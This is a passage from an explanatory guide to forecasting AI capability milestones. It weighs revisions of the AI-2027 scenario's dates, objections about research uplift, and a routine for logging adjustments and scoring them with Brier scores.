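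To turn the pace into a date, a forecaster divides the scenario's waiting time by the pace. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those waits become 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for this changed the February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

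*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check written in autumn 2025, had seemed much more favorable. It found that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and described this as roughly one month behind. But the scenario was less than six months old at the time. If five months of predicted progress takes six months, progress is running at 83% of the predicted pace, and at that pace the delay would grow to about four months by the start of 2027.

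The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The group itself estimated that research uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of leading laboratories had since risen above the prediction. That is a fair point about demand, but research uplift is much more closely related to the milestone.

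Lifland and Kokotajlo blamed the poor uplift grade mostly on a change in their own estimates. They had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was close to their original one for the start. By November 2026, they judged AI's effect on research to be well ahead of schedule. A swing from far behind to ahead in one year may reflect new information about the past as well as faster progress. Anyone who had stretched a forecast because of the 17% would have had to undo that within months.

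### Weigh the objections to the November revision

In November, Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that Mowshowitz quotes. Some readers thought the group had gone too far. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but became less comfortable with that position after more thought, according to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026).

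One of his objections concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People who expect that step to take a long time usually say that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. METR measured only the progress of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. This seems right, so a forecaster should use the report to move the date of the first milestone, and estimate the time between the two separately from its own evidence. The group's 35% to 65% chance of the harder milestone before 2028 allows for some doubt about that step.

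Tadepalli also thinks that staff at Anthropic exaggerate how much AI helps them. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as multiplying computing power by 7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 11. If AI gave Anthropic that speedup, the company should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its AI models. By a similar calculation, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either.

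When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models. By the same calculation, that implies work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, while Tadepalli's figure of 7 compares AI with no AI. The 1.3 leaves out GPT-5.2's contribution, so the full effect must be larger. Tadepalli agrees that it is probably larger, but not by much.

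He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, although it had seemed to have weaker internal ones. If AI's help with research decided who was ahead, a lab with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. This is suggestive, but nobody outside the companies knows how their internal models compare, and a company can also catch up by copying. Naam's records of real work at OpenAI and Google are a more direct reason for caution, because they cover the kind of work the November forecast is about.

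Mowshowitz had a different complaint, that people had changed their forecasts too late as well as too much. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. A forecaster who had given that figure proper weight would have had less to change in November. Some of the surprise may therefore have come from METR's reputation for independence. That reputation is a good reason to trust a number more, but forecasts should change less than if the number had been entirely new.

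Nobody can yet say who is right, and even what happens by the end of 2027 will settle less than people expect. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warns that if 2027 is ordinary, some people will say this discredits everyone who took seriously the possibility that it wouldn't be. He thinks they should lose some credibility, but not much. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, another gives 20%, and a reader trusts them equally. If it doesn't arrive, the reader should trust the second forecaster twice as much as the first, because the second gave that outcome 80% and the first gave it 40%. If it does arrive, the reader should trust the first three times as much as the second. In either case, the reader should still give some weight to the other forecaster's later predictions.

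### Keep score

A forecaster doesn't have to wait for the milestone to start learning from adjustments. The routine below takes a few minutes for each adjustment.

1. Write down the adjustment, its size and the reason before seeing the final date.
2. Choose nearer questions that depend on the same factor, and answer each one with and without the adjustment.
3. Write down what evidence would change the adjustment, and by how much.
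4. When that evidence arrives, change the factor and recalculate the date.

The first step guards against forgetting why an adjustment was made. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence fell from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and then to 2035 by mid-2024. He later wrote that he had forgotten why he made either change, although he could guess at some of the causes, so nobody can now tell whether his reasons were good.

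The table shows a log for the worked example in which slower computing, a missing method and a possible law lengthened the median wait from 3.0 to 4.4 years. The questions and thresholds are illustrative.

| Adjustment | Reason | Nearer question | Planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch the remaining time by 1.14 | Growth in chip sales has slowed | Will the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter more than double within a year? | If it triples, remove the stretch |
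| 30% chance that a missing method doubles the wait | Most AI systems can't learn continually | Will a public model learn a new job over a month without losing old skills by the end of next year? | If so, cut the chance to 15% |
| 25% chance of a law that stops work for a year | Support for a slower pace is growing | Will either house of Congress pass a bill that can halt training by the end of next year? | If not, cut the chance to 15% |

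Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had been more precise and had also predicted intermediate steps. The post then works out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be on track. Forecasters can choose questions for their own dates the same way. For example, if a time horizon has to double seven times in 28 months, at a steady pace it should double three times in the first year, which can be checked long before the deadline.

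The forecaster can score the answers with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 70% chance, the adjustment lowers this to 60%, and the event happens. The baseline scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the adjusted forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16, so the adjustment made this forecast worse.

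The result of one question is almost no evidence about whether an adjustment helps, because even a good adjustment often makes the score worse on a single question. If the true chance is 60%, the adjusted forecast scores better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.1. The forecaster would need around 380 independent questions before the average gain was twice its likely random error. If an adjustment correctly cuts the chance from 70% to 40%, about 43 questions are enough. Few AI forecasters will answer 380 questions about one factor, so most can't find out whether a small adjustment helps, which is another reason to leave it out.

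Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast shows the third step in practice. He wrote that he would shorten his timelines if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, though he thought a slowdown more likely. He would also treat revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones. He planned to redo his estimates once he had reliable data on coding speed-up. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that time horizons had kept growing at the fast pace and that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, and they moved their dates earlier. In August, the AI Futures Project added coding speed-up to its model. Because Kokotajlo had named the evidence in advance, readers can see that he didn't choose it afterwards to justify a date.

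But he didn't say how far each result would shift his forecast, which made it possible to count one result several times. The April revision used the new model Claude Opus 4.6 as an additional data point, as support for a shorter doubling time, and as the reason for cutting the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Each change may be reasonable alone, but deciding their sizes in advance would have made it easier to see whether the total was too large for one impressive model.

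The last step limits a correction to the parts of the forecast it concerns. In the worked example, cutting the chance of a missing method from 30% to 15% shortens the median wait from 4.4 years to 4.0 and the 90th percentile from 11.7 to 10.2. A forecaster who instead took five months off every date would get the median right but put the 90th percentile more than a year too late.

Redwood Research found a gap of about 20-fold on easily checked software tasks, instead of the expected fourfold. This is a good example of when to correct a single factor. The expected gap was too small by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, which is about nine months if each doubling takes four months. The full correction applies only to milestones made up of such tasks.

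It also helps to score each kind of factor separately. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the coming years that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The story's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves and a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2024. Its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. A forecaster with a similar record might leave their adjustments for computing power unchanged, but should use a much wider range for the chance of a new law.
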